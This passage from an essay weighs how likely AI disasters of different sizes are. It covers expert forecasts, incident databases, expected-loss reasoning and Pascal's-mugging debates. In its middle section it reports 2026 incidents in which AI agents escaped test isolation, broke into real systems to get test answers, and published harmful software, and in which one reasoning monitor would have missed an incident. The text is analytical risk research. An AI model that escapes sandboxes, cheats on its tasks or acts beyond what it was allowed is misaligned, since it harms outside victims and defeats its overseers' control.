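Saeri and colleagues also compared their results with a public forecasting question about whether AI would cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, and found them broadly consistent "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose check, because a true risk of 2.5% would be within a factor of ten of the panel's highest estimate. Even 2.5% would be a high risk of a million deaths in five years.

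The effect of mitigations is similarly uncertain. The panel thought that fairly ordinary efforts could cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by almost half. This is encouraging, but the study didn't cover which measures would work or what they would cost. The experts expected the largest reductions for risks they had initially rated as high, perhaps because they thought these were easier to reduce, or perhaps because high estimates have more room to fall.

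### Harms already on record

Harms at the low end of the range are already documented, so nobody has to rely on expert opinion to know they occur. Grey and Segerie (2025) report in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that a public database of AI incidents contains more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. These include self-driving car crashes, unfair treatment of job and loan applicants, and leaks of personal data. Another collection includes a fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, surrendering.

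These records show that the harms are real but are a poor guide to how often they happen. Some recorded cases are near misses, many harms never become public, and journalists may report more harms as interest in AI grows. A rising count could come from more harm, more reporting or more use of AI.

Forecasters can use small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of large ones, because rocks of all sizes hit the Earth in much the same way. But a biased hiring program and an engineered pandemic have very different causes, so records of the first don't help to predict the second. The method suits cyberattacks better, since a program that can break into one company might use the same skills against a hundred.

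Grey and Segerie divide harm into three levels. Individual and local harms affect up to hundreds of thousands of people. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects around 10% of humanity but still allows recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. This division usefully separates permanent losses from temporary ones. But a disaster that killed five million people would fall between the first two levels, even though it would be worse than almost any disaster in living memory.

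### AI agents in real computer systems

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed incidents of a kind that had previously been mostly speculation. The best known is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they found a way out, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. They also used login details that people had left exposed on a few other services.

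The damage seems to have been limited. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. According to Paubox, an email security company, Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and software.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the test. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on duty decided the test could continue.

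Experts disagree about what to call this behaviour. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, as saying that the agent had not "gone rogue", because it did what it was asked to do and cheated. That is a fair objection to headlines about a rebellious machine, but a break-in is no less harmful to the victim because the agent only wanted a good test score.

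Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own. In each, one of its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during a cybersecurity exercise. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In another, a model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real.

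Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the exercise.

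Anthropic found the first three incidents when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. When its researchers recreated the main features of the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Real incidents may therefore have been rare more because models were seldom in that situation than because of how they behaved in it. Anthropic is cautious about applying simulation results to the real world.

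These cases show that AI agents can get into real systems without permission and without anyone intending it, and that their developers may not notice in time. The companies reported no deaths or injuries, and it is still conjecture that similar behaviour could disable a hospital network or a power grid. One reason to think it unlikely is that the models were doing hacking exercises, mostly without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic also doesn't expect such behaviour in ordinary use. But safeguards can fail. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as unreal.

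### Attacks that kill many people

A deliberate attack could cause far more harm than an agent cheating on a test. The Delphi panel's estimate of 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks has a 95% confidence interval from 15.1% to 27.5%. The interval reflects how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but it doesn't account for errors that such experts share.

The category is also very broad, covering governments that build autonomous weapons, criminals who use ordinary AI tools to write malware, and terrorists who want help with a pathogen. We can't infer from the estimate how likely any one of these is to kill a million people, and a cyberattack that did enough financial damage would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

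Diseases have killed on this scale without AI. Grey and Segerie put the death toll of the 1918 flu pandemic at 50 to 100 million. It is uncertain how much AI would help somebody cause such a disaster on purpose. They argue that one determined person with AI's help might soon be able to do harm that once required teams of experts and a lot of money.

An invented example shows how AI could make a biological attack more likely. Suppose one person in ten million would like to release a deadly pathogen, which is about 800 people worldwide. If one person in 10,000 has the necessary skills, and skill is unrelated to motive, the expected number of people with both is 0.08, so there is probably nobody. If AI raised the share of people with the skills to one in 100, the expected number would rise a hundredfold, to eight, even though no more people wanted to release a pathogen.

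The example assumes that skill is the only obstacle. An attacker would also need equipment and materials, would have to avoid being caught, and might find that the model refused to help. If those other obstacles usually stop attackers, better advice from a chatbot would add little to the risk. Researchers can test part of this by comparing how well people complete laboratory tasks with and without AI, but they can't observe how many people would go on to attack.

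### Harm that builds up slowly

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that discussions of existential risk focus too much on sudden events. She calls this the decisive view and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". She proposes that an existential catastrophe could also be accumulative, as many smaller harms add up and interact until society can no longer recover.

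In a hypothetical country, convincing fakes have led people to distrust all news, automated fraud has weakened the banks, and ministries rely on software that no official understands. Each problem is manageable by itself. But when a serious epidemic arrives, people ignore health warnings, the government struggles to borrow money, and officials can't correct the software that distributes medical supplies. The epidemic is the immediate cause of the disaster, but the country might have coped with it ten years earlier.

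In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a related process they call gradual disempowerment. As Saeri and colleagues summarize the argument, ordinary people have some power today because economies, states and cultures need their labour, thinking and consent. Workers can strike, customers can buy elsewhere, and citizens can vote. If AI replaces people in more of these roles, such checks may weaken; a strike, for example, is a much weaker threat if the employer can run the business without the strikers.

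On this argument, people could lose control because each employer has a sensible reason to automate one more job, even if no machine is hostile and no company wants to take power. The loss would be an existential catastrophe if people could never reverse it. If they regained control after a few decades, it would be a very serious harm in the middle of the range.

The polycrisis model describes how crises in different systems make one another worse. Slow pressures leave several systems fragile, a sudden shock pushes one of them into crisis, and the damage spreads. Suppose the power grid and the banking system each have a 2% chance of failing in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.04%. But if a grid failure raises the chance of a banking failure to 50%, the chance that both fail is 1%, or 25 times as high, even though each system's overall chance of failing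 is still 2%. Experts who assess each risk separately, as the Delphi panel did, can estimate both chances correctly and still miss most of the danger.

Connections can also make societies safer. A power grid can draw electricity from its neighbours, and a healthy bank can lend to one in trouble. The polycrisis model is a reason to look for dangerous connections, but it is unclear whether AI creates more of them than it removes.

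There is plenty of evidence for the individual pressures, such as AI-assisted fraud and disinformation, and companies already use AI for work people used to do. But nobody has shown that these pressures are combining into a permanent loss of human control or the collapse of a society. The prediction that they will is hard to test, because a society that is coping well and one that is slowly losing its ability to cope might look much the same for years.

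The main disagreement is about whether people would correct the problem in time. Narayanan thinks slow change leaves time to respond, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a harm that weakens the means people would use to correct it. People could look for early evidence by checking whether strikes, boycotts and elections still change what companies and governments do in places where AI has taken over a lot of work.

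The Delphi panel gave power centralization, one of these slow harms, an 18.0% chance of catastrophe by 2030. One member called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", since the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. But the process might take decades, and the forecast covers only five years. These harms are also hard to compare with deaths. Saeri and colleagues put a permanent authoritarian takeover on the same level as a million deaths, but acknowledge that more than 100 million might be a closer equivalent.

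### What lawmakers count as catastrophic

Some American states have written laws about AI disasters far smaller than extinction. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. According to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

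New York's RAISE Act originally used a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The legislature replaced the whole text in 2026. The firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the new threshold as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, the same numbers as in California. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction.

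The California law has been in force since January 2026, and the New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* explains that the New York law will require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that some incidents have a 24-hour deadline, and that large developers must regularly give the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A similar Illinois law, also due to take effect at the start of 2027, requires independent audits.

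These rules may still change. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on November 29 that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws rested on an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. A bill in Congress would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors has since proposed letting states keep laws with stronger protections.

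The legal thresholds are far lower than those in most forecasts. Fifty deaths would be only "substantial" on the Delphi scale, where a catastrophe begins at one million. So a politician who supports these laws might not disagree with a forecaster who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely.

The laws show that governments can act on dangers between today's harms and extinction without first agreeing on how probable extinction is. A developer has to deal with a risk if it is foreseeable and material, regardless of anyone's estimate of that probability. The laws don't show that such disasters are likely, since legislators can be mistaken about risks too.

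It is less clear how much protection they provide. Most of the duties are to publish, assess and report, and New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have to register. New York's definition of a catastrophe also leaves out slow harms, because it requires a single incident that kills 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property. If AI weakened a country's economy and elections over 20 years without such an incident, the damage would not meet the definition.

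## How much weight should each part of the range receive?

Fifty deaths count as a catastrophe under California's and New York's laws, and extinction would kill 160 million times as many people. A government preparing for everything in between has a limited budget, so it has to decide how much to spend on each part of the range.

### Expected loss

The usual way to compare a likely small harm with an unlikely large one is expected loss, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 0.1% chance of 100,000 deaths both come to 100 expected deaths, so on this measure they deserve the same effort. Expected loss is a simple case of expected utility, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines for an act *A* as follows:

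EU(*A*) = sum over all outcomes *o* of P_A(*o*) × U(*o*)

Here P_A(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* if someone does *A*, and U(*o*) measures how good that outcome is. Counting expected deaths gives every death the same weight, however many other people die.

Gowers applies this to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who announced in 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was giving up his research to work on AI safety. Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That figure is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 5% to 4.9%, because 0.1% of 8.2 billion people is 8.2 million. A relative cut of 0.1% to a 5% risk would save only about 410,000 lives in expectation.

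Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves about eight million expected lives, whether the risk falls from 5% to 4.9% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. But somebody who puts the whole risk at 0.01% can't believe that any project will reduce it by that much. On that estimate, even removing the risk completely would save only 820,000 expected lives.

In his example, Gowers also rightly measures how much a project would change the risk. Even if a danger accounts for most of the expected deaths, spending money on it can be a poor choice if nobody knows how to reduce it.

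Calculating expected loss requires more detail than most forecasts provide. A forecaster might give a 0.5% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years and a 10% chance that it kills between a million and 800 million people. Extinction contributes 40 million expected deaths (0.5% of eight billion). The other outcome contributes 100,000 if the toll is close to a million and 80 million if it is close to 800 million. So the forecast doesn't show whether extinction or the middle of the range accounts for more of the expected deaths. That depends on how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises.

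### How the shape changes the answer

Suppose that every AI disaster kills at least 100 people, and that the chance of one killing more than *x* people is

P(deaths > *x*) = (*x*/100)^(−*a*)

Since only about eight billion people are alive, any larger result counts as eight billion. The number *a* determines how quickly disasters become less likely as they get larger. If *a* is 1, a disaster ten times as large is ten times less likely. If *a* is 1.5, it is about 32 times less likely, and if *a* is 0.5, only about three times.

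To find how many expected deaths come from disasters between two sizes, *L* and *U*, we multiply each death toll by its probability and add the results. For *a* = 1 this gives 100 × ln(*U*/*L*), which is 230 whenever *U* is ten times *L*. For other values it gives

(*a* / (1 − *a*)) × 100^*a* × (*U*^(1−*a*) − *L*^(1−*a*))

The table shows the expected deaths per disaster.

| Size of disaster | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 |
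|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 deaths | 205 | 230 | 216 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 65 | 230 | 684 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 | 230 | 21,600 |
| Everyone | 0.01 | 100 | 894,000 |
| All sizes, including those not shown | 300 | 1,920 | 1,790,000 |

If *a* is 1.5, about two-thirds of the expected deaths come from disasters that kill fewer than 1,000 people, so a planner could reasonably concentrate on ordinary accidents. If *a* is 0.5, half of the expected deaths come from extinction, although only one disaster in 8,900 causes it. Most of the rest come from disasters that kill more than a billion people.

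Every tenfold step deserves about the same weight only when *a* is close to 1. An even spread of effort is therefore right for only one shape of distribution, although people who want to plan for the whole range sometimes write as if it followed from taking the range seriously.

The last column shows a heavy tail, in which the probability of very large harms falls slowly as their size grows. If *a* is 1 or less and the harm has no limit, the expected loss is infinite, a problem the economist Martin Weitzman made famous in his work on climate change. The population limits the number of deaths, but when *a* is 0.5 the expected loss still depends mostly on that limit.

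If AI disasters followed this formula, we could estimate *a* by counting how many were large. Out of a hundred disasters, about 3, 10 or 32 would kill more than 1,000 people, depending on which column was correct. But there have not been a hundred such disasters, and small ones might not follow the same rule as large ones.

### How heavy is the tail for AI?

No one has measured the tail for deaths caused by AI. The nearest attempt concerns cyberattacks and software failures. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that hit at least two organizations. They found more than 150 events with losses below $1 billion, which they call kittens, along with four known catastrophes above that size. Events ten times as large were about 5.5 times rarer, which makes *a*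 about 0.74 in the formula above. Each tenfold step in size therefore adds about 1.8 times as much expected loss as the step below it.

This tail is fairly heavy, but it describes the number of organizations affected, weighted for differences in the number of claims each year. Henderson and colleagues also found that two other distributions, in which extreme events are rarer, fit the data about as well. They used their formula to estimate how often an event a hundred times as large as the biggest in their data would happen. The average estimate was once in 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. They suspect that even this is too pessimistic because people react. For example, as news of the NotPetya attack spread in 2017, companies it hadn't reached switched off their computers.

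Insurers have a direct stake in this question, since one enormous claim can bankrupt a company that charged too little. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes two trends in AI incidents. Between 2023 and 2025, its index of incidents roughly doubled each year while its index of use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80%. But the worst incidents became more serious. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and families were suing over deaths. If both trends continue, the average use of AI will become safer while the tail of losses gets heavier.

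The evidence for this is thin. Trout and colleagues call their data too noisy and too short for strong conclusions, and a few lawsuits don't establish a distribution. Trout also works for a company that insures AI, which would benefit if more businesses worried about the tail. The group argues more convincingly that because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business uses, one fault could harm thousands of customers at the same time. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains why ordinary insurance can't cover this. An insurer can pay for a house fire because most of its other customers' houses are not burning, but if a shared model fails, everyone who relies on it can claim at once. Customers wouldn't pay a premium high enough to cover that.

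*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that nobody has the loss records to calculate how strongly such failures would cluster, and recommends borrowing figures from cloud outages and similar events. Insurers have mostly responded by limiting what they cover. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), exclusions and limits on claims leave the economy largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

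*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a way to work with so little data. An analyst starts with the known failure record of a similar machine, such as an older warehouse robot, and adds a small probability of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. The analyst then corrects the numbers as records of the AI system come in. Suppose an ordinary failure costs $1,000 on average, and the analyst adds a 0.1% chance of a failure that costs $10 million on average. The ordinary failures contribute about $1,000 to the expected loss and the added ones contribute $10,000, so more than 90% of the expected loss comes from the part that the analyst guessed.

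*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes one way a heavy tail could arise. In its toy model, a quantity such as computing power or the intensity of attacks on a system varies at random near a critical value. There is no loss until the quantity crosses that value, when the system jumps to a very different state. Under certain assumptions about the jump, the losses have a heavy tail. Perrier doesn't fit the model to data, so it isn't evidence that AI behaves this way. But if AI did, a long record without serious accidents would be little guide to the size of the first one.

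A more basic problem is that a planner can't assign probabilities to disasters that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. In 2024 a US government programme gave insurers a precise description of an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and asked what they would have to pay. Under the paper's proposal, one team would describe imaginary AI disasters in equal detail, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their probability and cost. The teams would repeat this to add to the list of imagined disasters, though the probabilities would still be judgements.

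Judgements of this kind have sometimes been accurate. Trout and colleagues recall that nuclear insurers, with very little data, estimated about one serious accident in 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government report of the same period estimated one in 20,000 years. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. But reactors change slowly, and Trout and colleagues expect any statistics on AI agents to go out of date within months.

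### What if there is almost nothing in the middle?

In all three columns of the table, larger disasters are steadily rarer. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect that pattern from AI that is smarter than people. On their book's website, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* says such an AI is "overwhelmingly more likely" to kill everyone, because it would use up the Earth's resources for its own purposes. They discuss outcomes in which some people survive, but regard them as unlikely and don't want them to distract from extinction. They compare themselves to someone shouting to a friend who is about to drink poison that it will kill them. A brilliant doctor might save the friend but leave them paralysed, but that possibility is no reason to plan for paralysis.

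Someone less pessimistic might think that superhuman AI will either go well or kill everyone. Their distribution then has two peaks, with very little probability between them. A reasonable argument for this shape is that a system able to kill a billion people despite all resistance could probably kill everyone else too, while a system that would lose such a fight has reason to wait until it would win.

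Preparing for outcomes in the middle of the range achieves little if they are very unlikely. Suppose two forecasters both give extinction a 5% chance, but one gives a 10% chance to a disaster that kills ten million people and the other gives it 0.1%. Stockpiles and backup systems that would halve the death toll would save an expected 500,000 lives by the first forecaster's estimate and only 5,000 by the second's.

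But the two-peaked picture covers only one source of danger. Terrorists or badly supervised agents could cause disasters before anyone builds a superhuman system, so the full distribution has to include those disasters as well as the two peaks. If superhuman AI is still 20 years away, that leaves 20 years for them to happen. Some people who take a runaway AI seriously also put probability on the middle of the range. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a post on LessWrong, includes a significant chance of something only slightly worse than nuclear weapons.

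Gradual change could also produce outcomes in the middle of the range, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk or the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But a process can be gradual without producing disasters of gradually increasing size. In a comment on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, a reader imagines people handing more and more of the economy to an AI that governs well and cures diseases. Then one day the electricity and the deliveries stop, and most people starve. The AI takes over slowly, but deaths stay near zero until they jump almost to the maximum.

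Another commenter there argues that weaker systems would give warnings first, such as by lying or resisting attempts to switch them off. The 2026 break-ins support this to some extent, since the agents were nowhere near able to kill everyone. If such incidents lead people to change course, money spent on detecting them also reduces the risk of extinction. The same commenter expects Yudkowsky to reply that the warnings would come too late, because someone careless would soon build a more powerful system. The value of an early warning therefore depends on whether anyone can stop that person from building it.

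### Counting future generations

So far we have counted each death equally, which makes the death of everyone twice as bad as the death of half of humanity. That changes if we also count the people who would never be born. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 100 million births a year. Extinction would then kill eight billion people and prevent 100 trillion births. If humanity could fully recover from the death of four billion people, extinction would be about 25,000 times as bad as that disaster.

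When *a* is 1 in the table, extinction contributes 100 expected deaths, less than half as much as any tenfold step. Counting future lives raises this to about 1.25 million, which makes everything else negligible. This is why someone can accept that AI could cause harm anywhere on the range and still want to spend almost the whole budget on preventing extinction.

Some people dispute this reasoning by denying that failing to create a person is a loss in the way that a death is. Others doubt that the future would be so long. On the Effective Altruism Forum, David Mathers mentions Thorstad's argument that reducing one extinction risk is worth much less if another is likely to wipe out humanity within a few centuries. If the remaining risk were 1% a year, humanity would last another 100 years on average, and extinction now would prevent about ten billion births rather than 100 trillion.

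A long future can also add weight to the middle of the range. If a war that killed a billion people made later extinction even one percentage point more likely, the expected loss would be a trillion future lives, far more than the war's death toll. The long-term harm from a disaster that left behind a permanent dictatorship would also far exceed its death toll, if life under the dictatorship was bad enough.

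### When can people ignore a small probability?

If we count future generations, even extremely small probabilities matter. With *a* at 1.5, the chance that a disaster kills everyone is about one in 700 billion. If extinction prevents 100 trillion lives, the expected loss from extinction is about 140 future lives, almost half as many as all the immediate deaths in that column. If humanity would otherwise last a billion years, the expected loss is 140,000. A planner would then have to neglect frequent accidents because of a probability that nobody could estimate.

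Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to follow such calculations wherever they lead. In the standard example, Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a huge number of lives in return. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a trillion, so he promises to save a million trillion people. The expected benefit is now a million lives, and anyone who maximizes expected value hands over the wallet. If you become more sceptical, he can name a larger number. You could avoid this by lowering the probability at least as fast as his promises grow, but you would need a reason to do so.

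The St. Petersburg game raises the same problem without a dishonest stranger. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays you $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected payment (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the total is infinite. Someone who cared only about expected money would therefore pay everything they owned for one game, even though half of all players win just $2.

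Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Someone who follows this rule would not give up their wallet or savings for a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. The rule also seems to help critics of extinction warnings, who often compare those warnings to Pascal's mugging. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, an essay on Utilitarianism.net, discusses this response and others, such as putting an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be.

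A simple cut-off can exclude every possible outcome, though. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) imagines a game with many equally likely results. Suppose you receive a random whole number of dollars from −1 to 1,998. Each of the 2,000 results has a probability of 0.05%, so if you ignore everything below 0.1%, you ignore every result, including every win, even though the average prize is almost $1,000. Pruss takes this as a reason to refine the cut-off rather than abandon it. Someone could make the same mistake about extinction by splitting a 1% risk into 1,000 detailed stories with a probability of 0.001% each and dismissing them one at a time, without noticing that they add up to 1%.

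Repeated risks cause a similar difficulty. If each car journey has a one in ten million chance of killing somebody, every driver could ignore the risk, but a country whose people make a billion journeys a day would still have about 100 deaths a day.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that leaving out an improbable possibility also affects decisions about other things. Someone who assigns it zero probability won't take any bet on it, even one that costs a penny and pays a fortune.

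In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas consider a case where you are sure to receive something good, and someone offers to make it vastly better in exchange for reducing your chance of getting it by 1% of its current value. The trade seems well worth taking, and so does the next one on the same terms, but after 3,000 trades your chance of getting anything is about one in 12 trillion. They call someone who accepts every trade reckless, and someone who refuses at some point timid, since refusing means turning down an enormous improvement to avoid a very slight extra risk. They find that both policies have troubling consequences.

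We can set AI policy before philosophers solve these paradoxes, because the paradoxes involve probabilities like one in a trillion and most people in this dispute give far higher estimates. Pruss, who is trying to make discounting work, assumes the cut-off is below 1%. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, while a one-in-a-trillion chance means 0.008. So even without a cut-off, nobody would spend much on a one-in-a-trillion risk unless they gave enormous weight to future generations.

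A critic who wants to treat extinction by AI like Pascal's mugging therefore has to show that its probability is tiny. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* (From the New World) tries to do so, objecting to the habit of giving every imaginable disaster at least a 1% chance. The chance that 20 coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. The paper argues that large systems often behave like this, with probabilities very close to 0 or 1, and that past scientific and industrial revolutions all slowed down long before they produced anything like superintelligence.

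The essay is right that 1% is not a natural minimum for a probability. But the chance of tossing 40 heads in a row is about one in a trillion only if we are sure the coins are fair. If there is a 1% chance that they all have heads on both sides, the chance of 40 heads is slightly above 1%, and tossing more coins can't bring the chance of all heads below 1%. A critic who puts the chance of extinction at one in a trillion must be almost that certain of the reasoning behind the estimate, and nobody has a tested model of AI that could justify such certainty.

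Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection about the limits of people's own reasoning. The essay replies that evidence also builds up, and that its opponents haven't produced any against the historical pattern. One reader asked why the disappearance of other human species after *Homo sapiens* arrived doesn't count as evidence.

### Does uncertainty make AI safe?

Some people reject extinction warnings without claiming to know that the probability is tiny. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology. He said that no one had much idea what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring when they were new. He called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future, and thought that society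 should go ahead with AI.

Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander considered three ways Cowen's argument might work and tested them against an imaginary case in which a 100-mile-long alien starship is approaching Earth.

Perhaps Cowen is relying on the very low base rate for human extinction. But no alien ship has ever killed humanity either, and that wouldn't reassure anyone watching one arrive. The base rate also depends on the reference class. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has caused human extinction, but in about a dozen cases, by Alexander's count, a more intelligent human species has replaced an earlier one.

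Perhaps he means that extinction is only one of many possible futures. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they might be long dead. If we list 100 possibilities and treat them as equally likely, the chance that the aliens kill everyone is 1%. We could lower that figure by adding more possibilities, even though a longer list doesn't change what the aliens will do.

Or perhaps he means that we should treat a danger as nonexistent until someone proves it exists. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when people took the lack of evidence that the coronavirus spread between humans as a reason to relax, even though nobody had yet done a study.

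Alexander's criticism is convincing, but his rule for total uncertainty has a similar flaw. He says that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. The rule gives 50% to each of "AI will kill everyone", "AI will kill some people but not all" and "AI will kill nobody", for a total of 150%. Alexander based his own 33% estimate of extinction risk on other arguments.

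Cowen also argued, and the criticism doesn't refute this, that it is much easier to describe how things might be destroyed than how they will hold together, so people who keep thinking about the future can talk themselves into pessimism. This is a reason to be wary of vivid stories about extinction, but not to expect safety. One commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* observed that if everyone became radically uncertain, optimists would become more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Cowen's argument works equally well against Yudkowsky's near-certainty and against a critic's certainty that the risk is negligible.

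### Chappell's minimal argument

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell tries to use as few assumptions as possible. He reasons roughly as follows.

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, and there is at least a 1% chance that it will do so within five years.
2. We can't be confident that humanity would survive this for long.
3. Even if progress is slower, people could gradually lose control of their future.
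4. We shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or of losing control.

Conclusion: the risk from AI calls for urgent research and precautions.

The 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives within five years, not the chance that it kills everyone. If extinction followed in one case out of ten, the risk of extinction over those five years would be 0.1%, or about eight million expected deaths. That probability is still far higher than those in Pascal's mugging.

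The most detailed reply came from a commenter, fergusq, who is an AI researcher. He thinks the chance of superintelligence in any decade is far below 1%, because current language models can't work out what they are bad at and then learn it efficiently. He recalls that in 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do, and that a general-purpose electronic computer took another hundred years. He adds that even a 1% chance wouldn't make AI safety a good cause for donors, because companies, universities and governments already work on it and nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist.

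Events since January 2026 have weakened this last objection. Anthropic's simulations of the Claude break-ins are research on misbehaviour that could get worse as systems become more capable, though not on superintelligence itself. His point about existing effort is useful to a donor choosing between charities, but less useful to a government, since a risk can still be important when people are already working on it.

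Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, objected that nobody can test the claim that superintelligence has a 2% chance of arriving within ten years. If it doesn't arrive, a person who said 2% and a person who said 0.002% can both feel they were right. This is true, but the objection applies equally to the lower estimate.

Mathers showed how a sceptical person might still arrive at a figure worth worrying about. He supposed a 25% chance of human-level AI within a century, which is 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. Dividing by five, to allow for doubts about the near future, leaves 0.5% for the next ten years. He admitted that 25% might be much too high. Unlike the others, he also distinguished spending by society from charitable giving. He thinks society should spend something on this risk, but he gives his own money to animal welfare and doesn't know how much charitable money should go to AI.

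Vasco Grilo was the only person in the discussion to name a probability low enough to challenge the argument directly. He guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is one in ten million, or about 800 expected deaths. He knew of no quantitative model based on evidence that suggested a higher figure, though he offered none for his own. He still agreed that there should be some research and some precautions, and objected only to calling more of them urgent.

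## How do climate planners deal with uncertainty and worst cases?

The range argument depends on the claim that climate planners prepare for every level of harm and weigh each by its probability and size. Some economists have tried to design climate policy that way. But the scientists who write the standard scenarios of future emissions decline to assign probabilities to them, and the engineers who protect London from flooding put off their biggest decisions until they have measured more of the sea-level rise.

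Future warming depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit and on how strongly the climate responds. Scientists can study the response using physics and records of past temperatures, but these don't help them predict what governments and companies will do.

### How strongly the climate responds

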